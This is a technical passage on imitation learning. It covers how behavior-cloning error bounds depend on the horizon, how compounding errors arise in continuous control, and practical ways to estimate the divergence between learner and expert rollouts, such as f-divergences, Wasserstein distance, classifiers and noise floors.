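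This bound still depends on the horizon, because $L$ is $H$ times the average loss per step. If each step can also earn a point, then $R=H$ and the bound is $H^2$ times the average loss per step, which is quadratic again. A loss of 0.0002 per step is low enough to guarantee a good 500-step run but too high to guarantee anything about a 5,000-step run. The held-out estimate of $L$ also has sampling error. A state that appears in one expert run in a hundred is missing from 25 held-out demonstrations about 78% of the time, and the estimate then can't reveal that a learner gives the expert's action in that state almost no probability.

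### What a thousand demonstrations guarantee

Combining maximum likelihood with the reward bound, Foster and colleagues find that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $R=1$. With a million candidate policies, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 demonstrations, the logarithm is that of 40 million, about 17.5, and the limit is $8\times17.5/1000=0.14$. The learner's success rate is then at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

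A counting argument shows why longer runs do not require more demonstrations. Suppose every candidate policy is deterministic, and consider one that disagrees with the expert at one or more steps in 1.7% of runs. The chance that it matches all 1,000 demonstrations is $0.983^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100 million. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them matches every demonstration is below 5%. The length of a run does not enter this calculation, because each demonstration covers a whole run and a disagreement at any step rules the candidate out.

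With the same data, the older analysis first bounds the average error per step at about 0.017, then multiplies by $RH$. For 100 steps that gives 1.7, which is more than the total reward available. Both parts of the argument are tight separately, but their worst cases can't occur together. The per-step error reaches its bound when the learner errs at every step of a few runs. The factor of $H$ is needed only when each error falls in a different run.

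Counting wrong actions gives the same kind of guarantee as the log loss if the learner fits every demonstration perfectly. If training stops with a small average error $\varepsilon$, Foster and colleagues show that the return gap can again be as large as $RH\varepsilon$. Imperfect training does less harm under the log loss, where the penalty is proportional to $R$ times the remaining loss. But that loss is per demonstration, not per step, so comparing the two penalties requires converting the units.

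### Policies that reuse one rule at every step

These figures hold only if the size of the policy set does not grow with the horizon. This is true of a language model, and of a driving network that uses the same weights at every step. If the policy can use an unrelated rule at each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, so the guaranteed bound also grows with the horizon for a fixed number of demonstrations.

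| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | no growth | $H$ |
| Reward up to 1 at each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |

The bottom right entry matches the lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$ in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, where the expert can follow a different rule at each step, so demonstrations of step 10 contain no information about step 11. Most practical learners share their weights across steps, so they belong in the left column.

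In that column, querying the expert during training does not generally improve the dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an expected gap of at least order $H/n$, even if it can query the expert and knows the dynamics, and even though one wrong action loses at most one point of reward. DAgger regains its advantage on recoverable tasks when each step has its own rule. In that case, the reward lost from one mistake replaces $R$ in the bound.

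Interaction can help for other reasons. In one of their two-step tasks, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. A learner restricted to recordings must copy the pattern, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the pattern's complexity. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn from the expert how to correct it with the second, and the number of runs it needs does not depend on the pattern's complexity.

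### Experts that act at random

The disagreement measure stops working when the expert is random. If a driver passes obstacles on the left or the right with equal probability, a perfect copy of that driver makes the opposite choice half the time, so $\rho$ is at least 0.5 for an ideal learner. The summed log loss has the same defect, since the perfect copy has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ at every obstacle. An engineer who doesn't know how random the expert is can't tell how much of a hold-out loss comes from the learner's mistakes.

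Foster and colleagues therefore compare trajectory distributions directly and, up to logarithmic factors and constants, obtain

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\sigma^2\,D_H^2}+R\,D_H^2$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its own expected reward. It is at most $R^2$, and it is zero for a deterministic expert, which leaves only the second term. Otherwise, the first term dominates for large $n$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

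If each step can earn a point and $\sigma^2$ is as large as $H^2$, the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows with $H^2$, even for policies that use the same rule at every step. In the worst case, querying the expert cannot remove this growth. If no single action raises or lowers the expected reward by more than a constant, the number grows only linearly with $H$. The obstacle example meets this condition when both sides are equally safe.

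### Tests on walking, a game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks by controlling its joints. The expert was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The learner had the same architecture with new random weights, so the policies it could represent included the expert's. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every horizon. The return gap stayed about the same for horizons between 50 and 500 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari game with nine actions, the gap fell slightly on longer runs. They suggest that longer demonstrations help because they contain more examples.

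In the text task, by contrast, the gap increased with $H$ when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, had to close a string of open brackets in the right order using exactly $H$ symbols, and a second transformer imitated it. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task getting harder, which requires a more complex policy and so a larger $\ln|\Pi|$. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, and the product increased with $H$. That fits their explanation but does not rule out others. The result also shows a limit of the theorem, since a longer run in a real task often requires a more complex policy.

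They also checked whether the validation loss tracked the reward during a single Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. With the log loss, both the validation loss and a Hellinger distance estimated from sampled trajectories tracked the reward. With squared error, several saved policies had nearly equal validation losses but quite different rewards, while the Hellinger estimate still predicted the reward well. Policies trained with the two losses had similar final performance, so the choice of loss mattered more for judging the policies than for training them.

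### When no available policy matches the expert

All the guarantees so far assume realizability, which those experiments built in but which may not hold for a network imitating a human. Suppose the best policy in the set still errs at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's steps. When the loss counts wrong actions, Foster and colleagues bound the return gap by a term of order $RH\varepsilon$ plus the sampling error, and no analysis can improve this in general. They keep the horizon out of the log-loss guarantee only by assuming that some policy in the set is close to the expert in $\chi^2$ divergence over whole trajectories. This divergence becomes very large if the policy gives too little probability to actions the expert takes. An error rate of one in a thousand per step does not satisfy that assumption over several thousand steps.

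*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) bounds the learner's error by $C$ times the error of the best model in the set, apart from sampling error. For ordinary next-token prediction with the log loss, $C$ grows with the sequence length $H$. A more robust version reduces $C to about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no next-token objective can do better than order $H$. On a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a factor of 1,000 allows the learner an error of 1 even if the best model's error is 0.001.

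Rohatgi and Block prove that the demonstrations contain enough information to keep $C$ constant at any length if computing time is unlimited, so they are not the cause of this growth. When realizability fails, therefore, next-token prediction does amplify errors, and a low average loss per token gives little assurance about long outputs.

A learner with access to the environment can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then adopts a policy that maximises that reward plus a bonus for randomness. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses the set of policies this can produce when rewards are weighted sums of known features. It shows that the learner's trajectory-level KL divergence from the expert exceeds the smallest in the set by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$ in the number of demonstrations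 $n$, even if the set does not contain the expert. More demonstrations reduce only this excess, so if even the best policy in the set diverges a lot from the expert, the learner will too.

### A deviation that grows or shrinks

With continuous actions, a learner almost never matches the expert exactly, so its performance depends on how far small errors take it from the expert's path. Suppose a learner is 0.001 units off that path and each step multiplies the deviation by a constant factor. After 100 steps, the deviation is 13.8 units if the factor is 1.1 and 0.00000003 units if it is 0.9. If the learner also adds a new error of 0.001 units in the same direction at each step, the deviation reaches about 152 units with a factor of 1.1 and never exceeds 0.01 units with a factor of 0.9.

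The factor depends on the machine and on how the learner reacts when it is off the path. An expert that never leaves the path gives no examples of how to react there, so two learners with the same held-out error can have factors of 1.1 and 0.9.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a limit for the good case. Suppose that under the learner's control the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a factor $g<1$ per step, after an initial growth of at most $C$. Suppose also that the learner's action changes by at most $\Lambda$ units when the state moves by one unit. For costs that change gradually with states and actions, the excess cost of a rollout is then at most

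$$\frac{C\,(2+\Lambda)}{1-g}$$

times the expert-data error, which they measure as the distance between the learner's and the expert's actions, added over the steps. With $g=0.9$, $C=1$ and $\Lambda=1$, the multiplier is 30 at any horizon. The difficulty is that an engineer who has only recordings may be unable to tell whether the learner keeps the machine stable.

### Two machines that look the same on expert data

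It might seem that trouble of this kind requires an unstable machine, such as a broom balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues show that it can arise in machines that settle down by themselves. Their main theorem covers tasks in which disturbances die out exponentially fast both without any control and under the expert's control, and in which the expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner must be "simple", meaning that its average action varies smoothly with the state and any randomness it adds has the same distribution everywhere. For every algorithm that produces such learners from recordings, some task in the family has an execution error of at least a constant times

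$$\min\big(1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an expert-data error that some algorithm can achieve with $n$ demonstrations, and the cap depends on how sharply the learner's policy may bend. The growth factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem also applies to algorithms that know the cost function, provided they cannot run the machine.

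The proof uses two machines, each with a state of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and an action of two numbers, $u$ and $v$. For one choice of their parameter, the machines are

$$\text{A:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v$$

where a prime marks the next step. With no control, both return to zero. In A, the factor of 1.4 would make $x$ grow if it acted alone, but $y$ pulls $x$ back.

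The expert for machine A plays $u=-1.4x-0.6y$ and $v=0.6x$, and the expert for machine B plays $u=0.9x-0.6y$ and $v=0$. Both experts bring $x$ to zero in one step. If a demonstration starts with $x=0$, $x$ stays at zero, so both experts play $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, and both machines respond identically. It is therefore impossible to tell which machine produced such demonstrations, however many there are.

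A learner that copies the experts there also plays $-0.6y$, which cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$. In A, that influence kept the uncontrolled machine stable. The learner must now also choose a reaction $kx$ to $x$ itself, and the data do not determine $k$. A deviation in $x$ changes by a factor of $1.4+k$ per step in A and $k-0.9$ in B, so it shrinks in A only if $k$ is below $-0.4$ and in B only if $k$ is above $-0.1$. The best compromise, $k=-0.25$, makes deviations grow in size by a factor of 1.15 per step in both machines, and a deviation of 0.001 passes 1 within 50 steps.

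The learner could avoid this by doing nothing, but it would then fail to imitate the expert whenever $y$ is not zero. To make sure $x$ deviates, Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve that a finite number of examples cannot determine exactly. The learner's small error there pushes $x$ away from zero, and the learner's reaction then makes the deviation grow.

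Knowing the dynamics would solve the problem, since the learner could restrict itself to policies that keep the actual machine stable. A more complex policy would also solve it. For example, alternating $k$ between $-1.4$ and $0.9$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps in either machine, and the deviation grows by a factor of at most 2.3 before then. A learner with a memory could try one action and infer from the response which machine it controls. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the error can grow as $2^H$, up to a constant limit, whatever form the policy takes.

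They simulated a stable system of this kind and trained several learners on it. During one run of behavior cloning with a horizon of 32, the validation loss fell while the largest deviation in rollouts rose, so selecting the saved policy with the lowest loss would have been a poor choice. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, and over longer rollouts random actions did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and predicting several actions at once helped further. The system was designed to be hard, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen but not how often it happens with real robots.

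### Expert data that cover the neighbourhood

The two machines become distinguishable if the recordings include states where $x$ is not zero. Simchowitz and colleagues use this idea to prove a guarantee. The expert's states at each step after the first must have a probability density that changes gradually over a region containing nearly all of the states, with some margin. The expert must also keep the machine stable, although the machine may be unstable without it. If a smooth, deterministic learner then has a small enough error on expert data, its execution error grows only in proportion to $H$, apart from a small term for states near the region's edge.

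Spread-out data help because a smooth policy that is accurate across a whole region must have nearly the right slope there, and the slope determines how the policy reacts to small deviations. If the recorded states all lie on a line, a policy can be accurate along the line and have any slope across it. Random disturbances during data collection can spread the data out if the controls can push the state in every direction. The images that Pomerleau shifted and rotated for ALVINN served a similar purpose.

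The constants in this theorem are large. With two state dimensions, a 100-step run and disturbances that shrink by a tenth per step, the multiplier on the expert-data error is at least 320,000. The theorem shows that the growth is no longer exponential, but the bound would rarely be small enough to certify a particular robot.

### Where the two results conflict

The theorems are consistent because they require different things to be small. The return gap is at most $R\rho$ for continuous actions too, but there $\rho$ is usually 1, because even a steering angle that is wrong in the sixth decimal place counts as a disagreement. The bound then allows the learner to lose the whole reward. Simchowitz and colleagues demonstrate this for smooth functions learned from $n$ exact samples. The average distance from the true value can shrink as $1/n$, while in the worst case the prediction is not exactly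 right at any new point. With a finite list of actions, a learner can match the expert exactly through most runs and so stay on the expert's path in those runs.

The hard tasks of Simchowitz and colleagues let the learner choose from a set that contains the expert, so realizability does not explain the difference between the two results. Rounding every action to a grid makes exact agreement possible but does not remove the difficulty, because each rounded action differs slightly from the original and an unstable reaction can amplify that difference too.

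The disagreement is about what to expect in practice. Foster and colleagues argue that errors that build up in generated text probably come from difficulty learning the expert's distribution, and that next-token prediction need not cause them. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that in continuous control, recordings can be inadequate even when the expert is smooth and the machine is stable. The evidence for physical tasks is mixed. Walker2d has continuous actions and its expert was deterministic, so Foster and colleagues' theorem gives no useful limit there. Yet the return gap did not grow between 50 and 500 steps. The walking figure may have passed through enough different states for its recordings to resemble the spread-out case, though that is only a conjecture. Foster and colleagues leave open whether trajectory-level Hellinger distance is the right measure for control.

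## Measuring the divergence from rollouts

An engineer who can run the learner can measure its divergence from the expert directly instead of inferring it from prediction errors. This takes six steps: fix the start states, run the learner and the expert from them, choose features to describe each state, choose a distance, estimate that distance at each time step, and compare it with the distance between two groups of the expert's runs. A careless choice at any step can make the measured divergence large for a perfect copy of the expert or small for a failing learner.

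### Start states and runs

Neither policy has acted at step 1, so any difference between their states comes from the setup. If the demonstrations began with a ball near the middle of a table and the learner's tests begin with the ball anywhere, the divergence is large from the start. Starting both policies from the same list of states avoids this. In a simulator, the engineer can restore each starting state exactly and pair every expert run with a learner run, as the imitation gap requires. On a real table, the resets are only approximate, and the distance at step 1 measures their error.

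The start states should also be new to the learner and varied. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) warns that a single test episode can mislead, for instance when its seed, the random number that sets up the environment, also occurs in the expert's data. In *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Laskey (2018) objects that the usual reinforcement-learning benchmarks test mastery of one instance of a task, while an imitator should handle new ones. He built a simulator of traffic intersections with widely varying initial states to test this.

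Held-out demonstrations can serve as the expert's runs if their start states match those of the learner's runs. But people who collect demonstrations often delete the failures. If an expert fails in one run in ten and only its successes remain, a perfect copy will appear to diverge, because the copy's failures are still in the data. The engineer should keep the failed runs of both the expert and the learner.

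Running the learner in a learned model of the world takes no machine time, but it adds the model's errors to the measurement. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, bound the return gap by a multiple of the total variation measured inside such a model plus

$$\frac{\alpha\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state (in total variation), $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step, and $\gamma$ the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, this term is 100, which is also the largest total reward possible. Real models will often do better than this worst case, but the bound gives no assurance that they will.

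### States, actions or whole trajectories

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings that lack the expert's actions, warns that matching how often each state occurs does not always ensure similar behavior. Suppose a cleaning robot works for two steps in two rooms, A and B. The expert cleans A then B in half of its runs, and B then A in the other half. The learner starts in each room equally often but stays there. At each step, both the expert and the learner are in A half the time, so their state distributions match exactly. But the learner never follows any of the expert's trajectories, and it always leaves one room dirty.

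Recording actions distinguishes the two, because the expert's first action is to move and the learner's is to stay. *SR-Reward* (2025) relies on a one-to-one correspondence between a policy and its distribution of state-action pairs, which assumes that the policy chooses actions from the current state alone. If policies can remember earlier states, the distributions of pairs can match even when the trajectories differ. For example, if a corridor, C, joins the rooms, the expert might always leave it for the room it has not cleaned, while the learner always returns to the room it came from. Both turn towards A half the time when they are in the corridor, so the state-action pairs recorded there do not distinguish them.

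| Expert's runs | Learner's runs | States pooled over time | States at each step | State-action pairs at each step | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B or B, A | A, A or B, B | 0 | 0 | 1 at the first step | 1 |
| A, C, B or B, C, A | A, C, A or B, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are total variation distances. Those further right in the table capture more differences but take more data to estimate, and for whole trajectories the amount needed quickly becomes impractical.

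One compromise is to compare transitions, meaning pairs of successive states. These need no record of actions, so they suit demonstrations on video. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, use the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions of state trajectories is a sum over steps:

$$\sum_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\Big[\ln P^{\hat\pi}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)-\ln P^{\pi^*}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\Big]$$

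Fitting density models to the one-step transitions gives a trajectory-level divergence without estimating the probability of any whole trajectory. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, an assumption that doesn't hold in the corridor. *Learning from Observation* also points out that when the expert and learner have different bodies, the learner may be physically unable to reproduce some of the expert's transitions, and only the feasible ones are worth comparing.

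Another compromise is to add a summary of the past to the state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) adds the total reward collected so far. It proves that for any expert, including one with a memory, there is a policy that uses this expanded state and reaches each combination of state and reward total as often as the expert does at every step. In the two-room example without the corridor, suppose each step in A gives one point and each step in B gives none. The expert then collects exactly one point in every run, while the learner collects zero or two. Their average returns are the same, so the difference is visible only in the running total.

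### Features

A robot's full state includes joint angles, object positions and camera images, so the engineer has to decide which features to compare. For total variation, KL and Hellinger, leaving information out can reduce the divergence but never increase it. If the features include the gripper's position but not the cup's, a learner that closes its gripper on air looks the same as one that picks up the cup.

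Rafailov and colleagues prove an ordering of this kind for policies that receive only images. The divergence over images and actions is at most the divergence over true states and actions, which is at most the divergence over *latent* states and actions. A latent state is a learned summary of past images and actions that keeps all their information about the present state. A small divergence over images is therefore weak evidence that the policy matches the expert, since the images may not show what went wrong. A small divergence over latent states is stronger evidence, but only if the summaries retain that information.

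Too much detail in the recorded data can make the measured divergence large even when the learner copies the expert perfectly. If the expert's runs took place in the morning and the learner's in the afternoon, the shadows differ in every frame, and the total variation between the two sets of images is close to 1. Alternating expert and learner runs within one session prevents this, as does comparing object positions instead of raw images. A human demonstrator's hand at the edge of the picture can have the same effect.

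### The family of f-divergences

Ke and colleagues treat imitation learning as the minimization of an *f-divergence* between expert and learner. With expert probabilities $p$ and learner probabilities $q$, this is

$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[f(r_x)\big],\qquad r_x=p(x)/q(x)$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Choosing $f(u)=u\ln u$ gives the expert-to-learner KL, often called *forward* KL. Choosing $-\ln u$ gives the learner-to-expert or *reverse* KL, and $\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives total variation. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, also in this family, averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their equal mixture and never exceeds $\ln 2$.

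The choice matters most when the learner cannot copy everything the expert does. In Ke and colleagues' example, an expert passes a tree on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. A learner that can only output a single bell curve of steering angles can always go left, or it can spread its runs over the whole range and sometimes hit the tree. The table is based on the assumption that, when the learner spreads its runs, a third go left, a third go right and a third hit the tree.

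| Divergence | Always left | One run in three hits the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.41 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Only reverse KL is lower for the learner that never crashes. It is infinite for the other learner, which reaches a state the expert never did, whereas forward KL is infinite for the learner that never goes right. Reverse KL therefore ranks the two learners correctly for someone worried about straying, but it is infinite whether a learner crashes once in a thousand runs or in every run.

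In practice the expert's sample will have empty bins, and engineers often fill them with a small probability to keep the result finite. The result then depends on the probability they choose. If the expert's probability of hitting the tree is set at 0.001, the second learner's reverse KL is about 1.7, and at one in a million it is about 4.0. A bounded distance such as squared Hellinger avoids this problem, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that it never exceeds the KL divergence. The engineer can report it alongside the share of the learner's time spent where the expert has no data, which here is zero for the first learner and a third for the second.

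### Distances that use geometry

None of the f-divergences takes account of how far apart two states are, so a learner that drives one centimetre to the left of the expert's line can have a total variation of 1. The *Wasserstein distance* does take account of it. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other:

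$$W(p,q)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing states $x$ from the expert with states $y$ from the learner. For the offset of one centimetre, the Wasserstein distance is one centimetre. The distance also limits the loss of reward when reward changes gradually with the state. If the reward per step changes by at most 0.5 for each metre the state moves, then at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres the average reward per step can differ by at most 0.05.

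The distance between two states is hard to define. A heading error of 6 degrees is also an error of about 0.1 radians, so the choice of unit determines whether heading or position dominates the distance. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the units but treats all coordinates as equally important. Straight-line distance can also mislead, because two points on either side of a wall may be ten centimetres apart but a long drive from each other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) replaces straight-line distance with distance in a learned embedding, which is trained with a pseudo-reward of 1 for arriving at a given state.

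A kernel distance such as the *maximum mean discrepancy* compares average similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x,x'$ are independent draws from the expert's states, $y,y'$ are independent draws from the learner's, and $k$ measures similarity, for example $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2b^2}$ with a width $b$. The MMD is easy to compute from samples, but its value depends on $b$. The centimetre offset gives an MMD of about 0.10 if $b$ is ten centimetres and 1.41, the maximum, if $b$ is one millimetre.

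With a geometric distance, we can also compare whole trajectories using few runs, because two paths can be close without being identical. *MIMIC-D* (2025), which trains several robots to coordinate, computes the Wasserstein distance between the learner's set of paths and the expert's in its navigation tests, treating each path as one point. It measures the distance between two paths by the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.

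### Histograms and their noise floor

The simplest estimator divides the states into bins, counts how often each policy visits each bin, and applies the formula for the chosen distance. Even a perfect copy of the expert will rarely score zero, because two random samples rarely have exactly the same counts.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for total variation. Take two independent samples of $n$ states each from the same uniform distribution over $k$ bins. The two observed frequencies for a given bin differ by a roughly normal random amount with variance $2/(kn)$, whose average size is $2/\sqrt{\pi k n}$. Total variation is half the sum over the $k$ bins, which gives

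$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi k n}}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}$$

With 100 bins and 1,000 samples from each policy, the expected distance is about 0.18 even when the true distance is zero. Reducing this noise floor to 0.05 takes about 12,700 samples from each policy. Six features with ten bins each give a million bins, and the same floor would then take about 127 million samples from each policy. Histograms are therefore practical for only one or two features at a time. Coarser bins lower the floor but hide any drift smaller than a bin.

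Subtracting the floor from an estimate does not give the right answer either, because when the true distance is large, the random errors in different bins mostly cancel and the estimate is already close to the truth.

### Classifiers

With more features, an engineer can train a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. Suppose the test data contain equal numbers of both and the classifier is right with probability $a$. Let $S$ be the set of states that it assigns to the learner. Then

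$$a=\tfrac12\,q(S)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-p(S)\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(S)-p(S)=2a-1$$

Total variation is the largest such difference over all sets, so it is at least $2a-1$. In the van example, the expert drifts in 10% of steps and the learner in 40%. The best classifier assigns every drifted state to the learner and every other state to the expert. It is right 65% of the time, which gives a lower limit of 0.30, equal to the total variation between the two.

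A weaker classifier gives a smaller estimate of the divergence, so an accuracy of 50% may mean either that the policies match or that the classifier is poor. Ke and colleagues derive similar lower bounds for every f-divergence. They replace the divergence with the best score that any function of the state could achieve, then search only the functions that a network can represent.

The classifier's outputs can also be used to estimate KL. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, explain that on balanced data the *logit*, the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, approximates the log of the ratio of the two densities. In the van example, the ideal logit for "expert" is $\ln(0.9/0.6)=0.41$ in the centred state and $\ln(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$ in the drifted state. Its average over the expert's states is 0.23, which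 is the forward KL. If the data contain nine learner states for each expert state, every logit shifts by $\ln(1/9)=-2.2$, and the engineer has to correct for that.

Arenz and Neumann warn that the ratio is hard to estimate in high dimensions, especially in regions that one of the policies does not visit. These regions dominate the KL when a learner moves away from the expert. The accuracy limit is less sensitive to estimation errors there, because a state that only the learner visits counts as one correct answer however extreme its logit.

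The classifier's accuracy must be measured on rollouts it has not trained on. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so if frames from one rollout are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognize the rollout and achieve high accuracy even when the policy imitates the expert perfectly. The classifier will also use any difference in lighting between the expert's and the policy's rollouts. Inspecting the frames it classifies most confidently often reveals this reliance on lighting.

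### Correlated frames

The formula for the noise floor assumes independent samples, but frames from the same rollout are not independent. In the ditch example, the learner spends an average of 36.6 of its 100 steps in the ditch. Twenty rollouts give 2,000 frames. If these were independent, the estimated share of time in the ditch would have a standard error of 0.011. But a car that enters the ditch stays there for the rest of the rollout, so the actual standard error is 0.080. The 2,000 frames estimate this share about as precisely as 36 independent frames would.

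An accurate error bar therefore requires treating each rollout as the unit. The engineer can draw whole rollouts at random with replacement, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies.

Comparing the policies separately at each time step avoids the correlation, because frames from different rollouts are independent if their start states are, but it leaves few samples per comparison. With 20 rollouts per policy and only two equally likely bins, the noise floor at any one step is about 0.13. With the eleven or so rollouts per model that Cowling ran on a real arm, it would be 0.17. With this much noise, one can detect a learner that fails half the time but cannot rank two good ones.

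The curve over time still gives information that the pooled figure lacks. Beside the ditch, the true distance rises steadily from 0 at step 1 to 0.63 at step 100. For the learner that steers straight back from the shoulder, it stays near 0.01. At that level, usually none of 20 rollouts will be on the shoulder at any given step, so the learner's visits there show up only when the steps are pooled.

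The two calculations also differ when a learner follows the expert's route slightly more slowly. The learner's distance from the expert at each step grows as it falls behind, but its pooled distribution over positions stays close to the expert's. Whether the delay matters depends on the task, so computing both is useful.

### Runs that end early

Many simulators stop a run when the robot falls, so failed runs contribute fewer frames. If five of a learner's ten runs last the full 1,000 steps and the other five end at step 50, the failed runs contribute only 250 of the 5,250 frames, or about 5%. Pooling the frames therefore makes the learner look far better than it is, and a comparison at step 500 leaves out the failed runs.

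The remedy is to add an artificial "ended" state, called an *absorbing state*, and count the run as being there from when it ends until the horizon. In this example, the learner spends 47.5% of its time in that state. If the expert always finishes the full run, total variation is at least 0.475. Some imitation algorithms also use absorbing states in training. If runs can also end in success, success and failure should have separate end states.

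### The expert against itself

A divergence of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect copy of the expert would have scored. The engineer can estimate this from the expert's own rollouts. With 40 of them, the engineer can split them at random into two groups of 20, compute the distance between the groups the same way as for the learner, and repeat this for many splits. These distances estimate the noise floor, which is the divergence due to sampling alone. The engineer then compares the learner's 20 rollouts with 20 of the expert's, keeping the group sizes equal because the noise floor depends on them.

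This baseline includes the effects of correlated frames, the choice of bins and the estimator's own errors. Some fast approximations to Wasserstein distance give a positive value even when both samples are identical. A stricter test is to pool the learner's and the expert's rollouts, shuffle the labels many times, and check how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the distance under the original labels. If this happens often, the data do not show a divergence, though with few rollouts the test may miss one.

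When several people supplied the demonstrations, the divergence between one person and another gives a second baseline. A learner can diverge less from one demonstrator than two demonstrators diverge from each other. Whether that is close enough depends on whether the task allows all of the demonstrators' styles.

### Asking the expert in the learner's states

If the expert is available for questions, the engineer can measure on-policy action disagreement and avoid most of the estimation problem. Ke and colleagues give a bound that connects it with the distance between whole trajectories:

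$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{trajectories})\ \le\ H\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s),\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

For deterministic policies, the right side is the expected number of disagreements per run. If the expert would have disagreed with the learner an average of 0.05 times per run, the trajectory distributions differ by at most 0.05, regardless of the number of features. The estimate also has no noise floor, because a perfect copy of a deterministic expert has no disagreements in any sample. The bound is uninformative once the learner averages more than one disagreement per run.

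Laskey splits the number of disagreements in the learner's own runs into two parts. One is the number in the states that supplied the training data, and the other is the change when the learner's own states replace those. He calls the second part covariate shift. With the expert's states as the training data, the three learners from the ditch and shoulder examples have these values:

| Learner | On expert states | Added by its own states | Total per drive |
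|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shoulder, steers back | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Shoulder, drives straight on | 1.0 | 36.2 | 37.2 |

The second part is negative by the ditch, even though the learner spends over a third of its time in states the expert never visits. Action disagreement shows where the learner needs different training, but it can't replace a comparison of states.

The measurement also depends on how reliable the expert's answers are. Laskey found that having people correct recordings of a robot's runs afterwards could significantly degrade the result when they were teaching it to separate objects on a flat surface. Asking the person to label some of their own recorded states in the same way gives a baseline for disagreement. Experts trained by reinforcement learning answer consistently, but Laskey warns that they may be unstable in some regions of the workspace,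 and a learner that strays may end up there.

A comparison of actions is on-policy only if the states come from running the learner. *ExpertGen* (2026) measures what it calls distributional shift in states taken from demonstrations, by sampling 512 actions from each of two robot policies and computing a Wasserstein distance between them. This distance measures how much a policy's actions in those states changed after further training, but not which states the new actions lead to.

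### Training on the divergence

If the divergence can be estimated, a learner can also be trained to reduce it. Ke and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training a network to estimate the divergence of the learner's rollouts from the expert's data and updating the policy by reinforcement learning to lower that estimate.

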